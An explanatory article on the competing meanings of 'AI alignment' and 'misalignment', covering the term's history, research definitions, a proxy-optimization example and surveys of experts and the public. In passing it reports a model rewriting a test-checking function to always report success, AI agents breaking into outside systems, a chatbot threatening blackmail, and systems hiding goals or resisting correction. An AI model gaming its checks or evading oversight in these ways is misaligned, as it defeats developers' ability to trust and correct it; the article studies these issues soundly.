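# What the public and researchers mean by misaligned AI

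## Where the word "alignment" came from and how it reached the public

In artificial intelligence (AI), alignment means that what a system does, or aims to do, matches what some person or group wants from it. A system is misaligned when the two don't match. Researchers began to use the term around 2014 for a problem they expected from machines more intelligent than people. Companies later applied it to the everyday work of making chatbots helpful and polite, and journalists now use it for many of their readers' worries about AI.

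An engineer and a worried citizen could therefore both say "This AI is misaligned" and mean different things. The engineer may have watched a coding model tamper with the tests it was supposed to pass. She is using the narrow sense of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues or does something other than what its developers or users intended. The citizen may have in mind a video feed that keeps his children awake, and the feed may work exactly as its owner planned. He is using the broad sense, in which AI's effects run against people's interests, whether or not anyone intended those effects.

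### A word for a relation

In ordinary English, alignment is a relation between two things. A car's front wheels are aligned with each other, and a small party aligns itself with a larger one. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper on the competing uses of the term in machine learning, starts from this point of grammar. To call x aligned with y is to say that x and y agree. Anyone who calls an AI system aligned or misaligned should therefore say both what has to fit and what it has to fit.

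The word "alignment" doesn't specify what has to be aligned or with what standard. The first might be a model's individual replies, the goals it acquired in training, or a whole product together with the company that sells it and the people who use it. The standard might be the user's wishes, the manufacturer's plans, or the good of society. Jha and colleagues collect research definitions that differ on the standard. Some researchers want systems to act on human values, others on the goals and values "as envisioned by their designers", and others on the social norms of whatever community uses the product.

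A "principal" is the person or group whose intentions or interests a system is supposed to serve. Developers, paying customers and the general public are different principals, and they do not always want the same thing. A system can be aligned with one and misaligned with another, so saying that an AI is misaligned is incomplete until the speaker names the principal.

### From superintelligence to chatbots

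Concern that machines might pursue the wrong goals is older than the term "alignment". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter wrote a conference paper on "value alignment" in 2002, but few researchers took it up.

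Current usage goes back to the last weeks of 2014. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that his field should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reproduced his comment on its site. On 23 December the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, released a research agenda with a short post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

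Soares and Fallenstein argued that such a system might fail to be aligned even without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would have an incentive, by default, to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist operators who tried to correct it. They concluded that researchers would have to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, find a way to specify beneficial goals formally, and make sure that the agent helps its programmers repair the inevitable mistakes in the first version. Such systems did not exist, so the agenda cited a modest experiment from 2002 as evidence that search programs find unexpected routes. In that experiment, an algorithm was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals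 from nearby computers.

Russell returned to the subject in his reply to the 2015 annual question of Edge, a website that publishes short essays by scientists. "Being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions," he wrote. He gave the already well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paper clips. It might develop astonishing technology and use it to turn all the matter within reach into paper clips. He argued that household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share a good part of the human value system, so almost from the start the term could apply to everyday machines too.

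In May 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave a talk at Stanford called *The AI Alignment Problem*, a name that later became standard. He asked whether anyone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely (Yudkowsky, 2016). The same year, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) gave an example closer to existing technology, in which programmers train a system to play a video game by rewarding it for its score. If the system finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers care about. A more capable system finds more glitches, so making a system more capable can make the intended result less likely.

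The standard for alignment had shifted. Soares and Fallenstein wrote of human interests and Russell of human values, while Taylor and colleagues asked how to align systems with the interests of their operators. They also wanted those systems to pose no risk to society at large, a separate requirement because a system could serve an operator with bad or merely selfish aims and still put society at risk.

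Credit for coining the term depends on which phrase one counts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they introduced "AI alignment problem" in a 2014 paper with two colleagues, and that it replaced their own earlier name, the "friendly AI problem", and other writers' "control problem". Russell's "value alignment problem" appeared in print at about the same time. Jha and colleagues date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016 and find that academics and industry researchers adopted it from 2018 onwards. In 2018 Rohin Shah launched a newsletter with "alignment" in its name, and an online research forum followed, also with the word in its name. Russell moved away from the word and put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

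### How developers train a language model

The meaning of "alignment" changed again with chatbots, and the change is hard to follow without knowing roughly how companies make them. To build a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, a developer first runs an enormous amount of text through it and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. After this stage, which engineers call pretraining, the model can continue a passage convincingly, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

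A further stage turns the predictor into an assistant. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Punto Informatico's *Disallineamento dell'AI*, an autumn 2026 explainer from the Italian technology site, describes in lay terms. People rank several answers to the same request, and developers then train the model to produce the kind of answer that the rankers prefer. Because nobody can rank millions of answers by hand, developers usually train a second model to predict the rankings and use its scores to train the first. In December 2022, the AI company Anthropic introduced an additional method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers against a written list of principles. Developers also reward models for succeeding at tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test.

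In all of these methods, the developer rewards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, such as a high ranking in place of a good answer or a passed test in place of working code. Usually, a response that scores well on the proxy is also what the developer wants. A public exception came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT agree enthusiastically with almost anything. The training had succeeded in pleasing users in the moment, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted, according to Punto Informatico, that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions such as the thumbs-up button.

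This account also helps with the word "goal", which can suggest that a program has desires. Taylor and colleagues used the word in a weaker sense, in which a system "has goals" if it is optimizing some objective function, or mathematical score. The word is used even more loosely for language models. Saying that a model aims at approval means that training has left it with a strong tendency to produce whatever wins approval, and leaves open whether the model has an inner life.

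In January 2022, OpenAI applied human feedback to a model called InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concluded, in a sentence quoted by Jha and colleagues, that "these models are not aligned with their users". Seven years earlier, the opposite of an aligned system had been a superintelligence that took humanity's resources, but now it could also be a program that gave a useless answer. Jha and colleagues count three research ideals that share the name today: reliability at tasks, good effects on society, and the avoidance of a takeover by machines.

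### The word in public

General readers had their first long introduction to the term in October 2020, when the American writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, a book based on interviews with researchers. Christian covered technical questions about reward and imitation, but he began with software already in use. His examples included COMPAS, a program for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, which journalists at ProPublica had investigated and critics had accused of bias towards certain demographic groups. Readers who learned the word from this book would therefore apply it to unfair software in use as well as to the dangers of future machines. Christian was careful in giving the technical term this wider meaning, since the book's subtitle refers to human values in general.

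When the Harvard Gazette (2023) asked scholars for their words of the year, the psychologist Steven Pinker chose "alignment", which he called the "catchword" for concerns about whether AI systems have the same goals as humans. Another passage in the same feature presents alignment as a matter of outputs and manners, and compares it to teaching a very clever parrot not to embarrass its owner in front of a grandmother, so readers got two different accounts of what has to be aligned. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses the word, referring to "alignment with human intent", though Jha and colleagues criticize its provisions on auditing for not distinguishing between kinds of alignment.

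Two press examples from 2026 give an idea of current usage. On 11 April the Brazilian business magazine Exame explained the English term to a general audience. *Conheça o 'AI alignment'* (2026) defines it as the challenge of getting AI systems to act in line with human objectives, which is close to the narrow sense. Its everyday examples of misalignment, however, are a chatbot that answers with too much confidence and one that takes an instruction too literally. It also warns of inaccurate and biased responses.

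The other example dates from the autumn, after agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into outside computer systems. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* calls "misaligned" tech industry jargon for behaviour that departs from the goals humans set, violates ethical precepts or breaks the law. An action can fail one of these three standards and pass the others. The commentator then asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?", and points out that the interests of AI executives differ from those of American workers and of people in the developing world. This moves the discussion from the narrow sense to the broad one within two paragraphs. The questions are fair, but a technical repair to the model would not answer them.

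### Misalignment, misuse and incompetence

The broad sense covers nearly every way AI can harm people. The narrow sense excludes two kinds of harm in particular.

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system that does what they ask. For example, a fraudster misuses a chatbot when he has it write convincing fake letters from a bank. The fault lies with him, or perhaps with a developer who failed to train the model to refuse. If the developer had trained it to refuse and it wrote the letters anyway, the case is both misuse by the fraudster and a departure from the developer's intention.

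An AI system is incompetent when it fails because it cannot do the task, rather than because it is aiming at something else. For example, a chatbot may invent a court case because it has no reliable record of the real ones, an error engineers call a hallucination. Punto Informatico distinguishes this kind of error from misalignment, which concerns the system's purpose. Its example of misalignment is a case OpenAI described in March 2025, in which a model in training had to make some code pass a set of tests and rewrote the checking function so that it always reported success. The two problems need different remedies, since access to trustworthy documents reduces hallucinations but does not stop a model that has learned to cheat on tests.

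The line is less firm in practice. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that the US army supposedly built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did remarkably well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network was sorting pictures by brightness. This could be called incompetence, since the network could not recognize a tank, or successful pursuit of the wrong target. Exame's overconfident chatbot is ambiguous in the same way. Missing knowledge explains the wrong answer, but the confident tone may come from training that rewarded answers for sounding sure. Some researchers do not try to separate the two at all. Under the view of alignment that Jha and colleagues call task reliability, any output short of the most competent one possible counts as misaligned.

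AI can also cause harm without a fraudster or a malfunction. A recommender system, the software that chooses the next video or post, may maximize clicks as its owner wishes and leave its users addicted or more hostile to one another. If the owner's intentions set the standard, this is misalignment only in the broad sense. A program can also depart from its programmers' intentions without hurting anyone, as when a game-playing program exploits a glitch to raise its score.

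## What researchers mean by alignment

Some research definitions of alignment are based on a system's goals, while others are based on its outputs or its effects on society. For example, a recommender system that keeps its users hooked for its owner's profit is misaligned under some definitions and aligned under others.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, proposed a deliberately narrow definition: an AI system is aligned with its operator, the person directing it, if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this "intent alignment" to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave the paper-clip machine as the standard example of failure.

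Under Christiano's definition, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. He compares it to a human assistant who does her best for her employer but may misunderstand an instruction, or miss a side effect because she doesn't know enough about the world. More knowledge would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. If a system buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the purchase as aligned behaviour because the system was trying to get what the operator wanted. By the same reasoning, a system that bought the right fruit only to earn trust it would later abuse is misaligned, even though the operator got the fruit they wanted.

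The definition separates motivation from competence. The argument for this is that motivation seems the more urgent problem. A well-meaning system will make mistakes, but they are less likely to be catastrophic than what a capable system might achieve with the wrong aim. But the definition then treats some of the hardest problems as matters of competence. A well-meaning system might fail to protect people from manipulation by other AI systems, or give them new powers and entertainments faster than their judgement can adapt. The distinction is also sometimes unclear. Suppose a system infers a woman's wishes from her behaviour, but false assumptions about how people behave lead it to an entirely wrong picture of her. It is hard to say whether the system is trying to help her and failing, or pursuing something else. Christiano conceded that his definition was imprecise, since nobody knows exactly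 what "trying" means for a computer program.

Recent definitions still refer to intentions but often drop the word "trying". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind say that misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They use "knowingly" unusually broadly, to cover any harm whose cause lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle have predicted it. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the cause lies outside the system, and DeepMind calls the joke a mistake. If the training had rewarded the chatbot for mocking mourners, the same joke would be misalignment. The definition also requires harm, so a program that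 exploits a video game glitch without hurting anyone would not count as misaligned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its example is an early version of a well-known chatbot that threatened to blackmail and ruin a user, which counts as misaligned because nobody had intended such outputs. But a society's intentions are much harder to establish than a developer's, and because the context determines whose intentions count, the same word can describe both a faulty product and a conflict with the public.

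*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also counts conflicts with ethical standards as misalignment. It quotes IBM, whose list of "misaligned actions" includes using an AI agent for purposes beyond its intended use, though this is misuse by a person.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, says that people usually tell these cases apart by asking who wanted the bad outcome. It is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if nobody in charge wanted it and it happened through error. Grace doubts that these categories help much with real scenarios. She thinks AI will likely give some people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they don't own or don't care about. Intent alignment would not prevent this, and it could even make deliberate harm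 easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle.

### Gabriel's six targets

"What the operator wants" also needs a definition. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to build values or principles into a machine, and a normative part, which ones to build in. He compares six possible targets for alignment. An invented case helps to tell them apart. Late one evening, a tired woman says to the assistant in her television, "Put something on."

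An assistant aligned with her instructions could play anything, even a test card. Few researchers want machines to be this literal. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also cites a program that scored highly in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by going in circles and never finishing the race.

An assistant aligned with her expressed intentions would understand that she means something she'll enjoy, at a volume that doesn't wake the household. To understand this, it would need a good grasp of language and unspoken customs. Her intention could still be irrational, misinformed or harmful. A machine that works much faster than people will also face choices that nobody has formed an intention about.

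Her revealed preferences are the ones her behaviour shows. If she has watched three thrillers in a row on other nights, an assistant that follows these preferences will start another thriller. Behaviour can be observed, but many different sets of preferences can explain it, and everyday choices reveal little about what someone would want in rare situations such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, sometimes because of addiction, and some people want to restrict or hurt others. Gabriel adds the economist Amartya Sen's point that someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want very little.

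A person's informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and informed, perhaps a film that ends before midnight. To serve these, developers need a standard for correcting the preferences she actually shows. Even a fully informed person can want to harm herself or someone else.

An assistant that served her interest or well-being would do what is objectively best for her and might suggest going to bed. Gabriel sees much merit in this target because people broadly agree on the core elements of well-being, such as health, security and social relationships. But stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Well-being also does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether animals and people not yet born should count.

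A system aligned with values does what an individual or a society defines as morally right. It might refuse to play a stolen film even if the woman asked for it. Gabriel prefers this target, partly because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a principle could let people direct a machine as they please unless they would harm someone else. Somebody still has to decide which values to use and who gets to choose them. Gabriel thinks philosophers should look for a fair way for people who disagree to choose principles, rather than wait for proof of the one true moral theory.

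Researchers often confuse these targets, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats Gabriel's list and reports that developers rely heavily on preferences, for instance by giving users more of what they click on. It also reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. The definitions from 2025 and 2026 mostly name intentions, and *Unmitigated?* adds values and ethics. Another popular formula is that systems should be honest, harmless and helpful, as *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) notes. This combines several of Gabriel's targets, because a helpful system serves the user's intentions or preferences, and a harmless one must also take other people's interests into account.

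### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" to distinguish two ways a developer can miss a chosen target. Outer alignment means that the score used in training matches what the programmers intended. Inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that score, and not something else that was correlated with it during training.

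The original definitions are stricter. Hubinger and colleagues call a program an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that rate highly on an objective represented inside it. A training process is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's internal numbers. They call it the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. Sometimes the trained network also runs a search of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from Greek, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

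Many useful things are not optimizers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Human brains do search for ways to achieve goals. Roughly speaking, evolution selected them for passing on genes, yet people pursue goals of their own, and those who decide not to have children do badly by that standard. Hubinger and colleagues offer this example only as an analogy.

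They also describe a simple maze. A program earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and during training all the doors happen to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" therefore earn the same reward, so the programmers can't tell from the scores which rule the program has learned. They then move it to a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. If it learned to find doors, it will go to the blue door, but if it learned to find red things, it will navigate skilfully to the wrong object. In that case it fails because it learned a different goal from the one intended, even though the reward was right and it can still navigate.

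By 2025 applied researchers were using the pair as standard terms. *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), which tests language models on a Nordic system for classifying hospital cases, presents the pair as a common way to divide the alignment problem. DeepMind's researchers similarly separate flaws in training data or rewards from flawed beliefs or goals inside a model. The examples in *Unmitigated?* are reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in how it is scored, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it carries a wrong goal into new situations, as in the maze.

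In *Alignment via Generalization*, the alignment problem is the gap between what people really want from a system and the proxy it learns from. In some fields this gap is very small. For example, if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound computer program checks the proof, a proof that passes is exactly what people wanted. Most requests have no such checker. The gap is likely to matter more as models improve, partly because people give them tasks that are harder to specify.

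### A proxy with numbers

A simple example shows how a system can do better by its proxy and worse by the true objective. Imagine an AI system that prepares news summaries and has ten units of effort to divide between accuracy (a) and engagement (e). The true value of a summary is √a + √e, so the first units of effort spent on each count most. Raising accuracy from 0 to 1 adds a full point, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17. The company can easily count clicks but can't easily measure accuracy, so it rewards the system for √e alone.

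| Effort on accuracy (a) | Effort on engagement (e) | Proxy: √e | True value: √a + √e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Suppose the system starts with eight units of effort on accuracy and two on engagement. As it moves units to engagement, the proxy and the true value both rise at first, and anyone watching the clicks would conclude that the training works. The true value peaks at 4.47, with five units on each. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. The system ends with all ten units on engagement and a true value of 3.16, 29 per cent below its peak. The last unit moved does the most harm, lowering the true value by 0.84 while adding 0.16 to the proxy.

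Nobody in this example wants to harm the readers. The system finds the exact maximum of the score the company chose, so greater skill at the task would not help.

The example simplifies a model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper for the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but includes only some of them in the objective she gives a robot. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means having less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's work settles into a final state, every attribute she left out ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so it would not have finished.

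How much value is lost depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. In the news example, effort cannot go below zero, which limits the loss. In the general model, if a neglected attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes total value below any given level. This result assumes that there is no feasible way to keep total value at a given level while some attribute rises or falls without limit.

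Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but she rewards only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The system eventually destroys value whichever two attributes she rewards.

The same paper offers two remedies. The designer can use a score that covers the whole state of the world, which lets her reward the system for leaving alone whatever she did not mention, or she can revise the score at regular intervals. In the news example, the company might start rewarding accuracy once the split has passed five and five. Companies do intervene in this way, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update to ChatGPT. The paper's mathematical model, in which the score never changes,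 therefore describes a worst case. The conference's reviewers were also concerned about whether the results apply to current real-world settings, according to the published summary of their opinions, NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Researchers still draw on the paper. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites it among works on limiting a system's power to optimize, as a safeguard against badly specified objectives.

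The choice of √a + √e as the true value reflects what the readers, or a conscientious editor, would want. An owner who cares only about clicks would use √e instead, and by his standard the final split is a complete success.

### Three ideals with one name

Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals that differ in what should be aligned and with what, so whether the news system counts as aligned would depend on the ideal used.

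Researchers working on task reliability want a system's measurable behaviour on particular tasks to match its developers' intentions. They might train a language model to follow instructions or to make up fewer facts. Incompetence counts as misalignment in this sense, so Christiano's well-meaning apple buyer would count as misaligned. The news system would count as aligned if its developers wanted clicks.

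Social judiciousness requires AI systems to meet an external moral or social standard. It applies to the systems as people actually use them, together with the institutions around them. A system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society, such as misinformation, inequality, addiction or polarization. The news system fails this standard, whatever its owner intended. Jha and colleagues trace such failures to powerful or malicious people who use AI for their own ends, and to training data that is biased, unrepresentative or unreliable, as when software for predicting crime learns from the records of an unjust police force. Both misuse and incompetence can count as misalignment under this ideal.

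Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that are at least as capable as people. Alignment in this sense requires that pursuing the target a system optimizes for should not lead it to seize control from humans. A system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Its competence makes it dangerous, because a very capable system with a harmful target would have reason to hide that target until nobody could stop it. Researchers can't yet examine such systems, so they often study stand-ins, such as the apparent preferences of current models. They would have little interest in the news system's neglect of accuracy unless it pointed to something more general about how models acquire goals.

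Social judiciousness is close to the broad sense of misalignment. Both depend on a product's effects on people, so a product can fail either standard even when it works exactly as its maker planned. Social judiciousness is narrower, however. A chatbot's bad advice to a single patient runs against her interests, but it is a failure of social judiciousness only if it is part of an undesirable trend. Researchers don't always call such problems "alignment", although some have begun to speak of "thick alignment". Still, some academics who study polarization and addiction share the concern of the citizen who calls his children's video feed misaligned.

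Researchers therefore disagree with each other as well as with the public. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of citations by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in "AI ethics" (mostly concerned with social judiciousness) and "AI safety" (mostly concerned with takeover) tend to cite their own side. The two sides disagree partly about facts. Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it implausible.

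### What AI experts know and believe

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked AI experts directly about such beliefs. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academic researchers and 16 per cent worked in industry. Only 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

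Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with experts. They rated the statements again after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned of technological risks, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

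| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Scalable oversight means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Coherent extrapolated volition, which is similar to Gabriel's informed preferences, is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Field's abstract reports that 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which is too low, since 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

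A third of these professionals had at most heard of the alignment problem, even though magazines now explain the term to their readers. Specialists often know little about neighbouring specialities, and over 40 per cent of respondents were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields and with empirical risk minimization, two established ideas from machine learning. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so those who said they knew the alignment problem well may have had different problems in mind.

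Field found that answers to the nine statements formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", respondents who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", respondents who agreed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

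Few experts belong wholly to one camp. Since 43 per cent called catastrophic risks overstated and 77 per cent said researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Overall, 37 per cent expected AI to remain a tool without goals, and 51 per cent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation.

People who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold the tool view. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But scepticism could just as easily lead to unfamiliarity, because people who find the idea of AI risk implausible have little reason to read about it. Safety researchers, who know the terms best, also chose their profession partly because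 they were worried. The correlations were modest (−0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated). The experiment with the reading texts might have helped to show whether familiarity changes opinions, but opinions shifted only slightly, and Field could not show a significant effect.

The sample limits what one can conclude about experts in general. About nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire, and the safety group had at most about ten people. Field collected the answers before the agent break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some minds about whether AI is only a tool.

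When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another named slow harms to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. Both respondents had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They were worried about misalignment in the broad sense.

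## What people say is wrong with AI, in their own words

Unlike Field's respondents, most people have no training in machine learning. No published survey appears to have asked a sample of the general public to define "misaligned" or "AI alignment".

The closest studies use a meaning of alignment that researchers chose. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of German and American public opinion, defines alignment as making models act on the intentions and values of their developers or deployers. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, asked 2,000 Americans about 13 challenges in governing AI, including one it labelled "value alignment". On average, respondents gave that challenge a 60 per cent chance of affecting large numbers of Americans. They rated its importance at 2.55, about the same as hiring bias or autonomous weapons, and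 the averages for all 13 challenges lay between 2.47 and 2.62. Anyone who wants to know what ordinary people would mean by a misaligned AI has to infer it from their complaints.

### Why pollsters avoid jargon

Eileen Yam directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute. She told 80,000 Hours, a podcast that often covers AI risk, why her surveys leave out technical terms. About half of American adults have no college degree, and most people don't spend their days thinking about AI, so Pew asks about broad attitudes and would not use a term such as "algorithmic bias". She thinks even saying that AI recognizes patterns in data is too hard. She imagines a retired aunt, who hasn't used a computer at work for at least a decade, wondering what data and patterns are.

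Pew usually doesn't explain its questions, because Yam wants to learn what people read into them. When Pew asked what role AI should play in judging whether two people could fall in love, 66 per cent said none. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was surprised because he had thought of dating apps and their matching algorithms. Yam pointed out that the question didn't mention apps, and that someone who would never use one might picture something else.

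Undefined jargon can make poll results hard to interpret. For *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the Sentience Institute asked American adults when three kinds of AI would arrive, without defining them. The median forecast was two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Many researchers use the first two terms for much the same thing, so the three-year gap is puzzling. Perhaps respondents took "general" to mean a program that does a bit of everything, but the forecasts don't show whether they did.

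A question about misaligned AI would have the same problem. Many people would guess at the meaning if the question didn't define the term, and would be judging the pollster's idea instead of their own if it did. Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, and researchers later sort the answers into categories. This avoids both problems but creates others.

### Eleven kinds of danger

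The most useful set of open answers comes from *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the American online polling company Civiqs. It conducted 10,890 interviews with members of its panel, polling every day from 26 April to 27 August 2025. Civiqs estimated that 19 per cent of Americans trusted AI technology to be safe, 65 per cent did not and 16 per cent were unsure. It also asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and analysed 4,565 typed answers.

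The largest group, 21 per cent, named misinformation, mistakes and false output. Some had received wrong answers themselves. Others worried that people would believe confident-sounding answers and base important decisions on them. Another 14 per cent named malicious use by scammers, hackers, propagandists and other "bad actors", and 12 per cent named a lack of control and regulation.

Dependence and the loss of critical thinking came next, at 11 per cent. "It's making people stupider," one respondent wrote, and others feared that chatbots would replace friends. Job losses and other social or economic effects accounted for 9 per cent. One of these respondents was not afraid of AI but added, "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud made up 8 per cent, as did the fear that AI would become autonomous. Privacy and biased output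 accounted for 7 per cent each. The least common concerns were environmental damage (2 per cent) and effects on education, including cheating (1 per cent).

These figures are shares of the people who named a danger, although Civiqs describes them as shares of Americans. Civiqs left out people who said that AI isn't unsafe or who seemed confused or unsure.

### Sorting the complaints

Civiqs grouped the answers by subject. To see how they relate to misalignment, we have to regroup them by what has gone wrong. The system may be unable to do the task (incompetence), or a person may use it to do harm (misuse). The system may pursue or do something its makers didn't intend (misalignment in the narrow sense). Or it may work as planned and still leave people worse off. Misalignment in the broad sense covers nearly everything on the list, so this last group includes only the broad-sense cases that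 don't fit the other three.

Most respondents describe a harm without mentioning anyone's intentions. A harm alone doesn't show that a system was misaligned, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out. The table lists each category under the heading that best fits Civiqs's description and the answers it quotes. A question mark shows where else some of the answers could fit.

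| What people named | Incompetence | Misuse | Broad sense only | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes, false output | 21% | ? | | ? |
| Malicious use by bad actors | | 14% | | |
| Lack of control and regulation | | | 12% | ? |
| Dependence, loss of critical thinking | | | 11% | |
| Job losses, social and economic impact | | | 9% | |
| Deepfakes, impersonation, identity fraud | | 8% | | |
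| AI becoming autonomous | | | | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | | ? | 7% | |
| Biased programming and output | ? | | 7% | ? |
| Environmental impact | | | 2% | |
| Effects on education, cheating | | 1% | ? | |
| **Total** | **21%** | **23%** | **48%** | **8%** |

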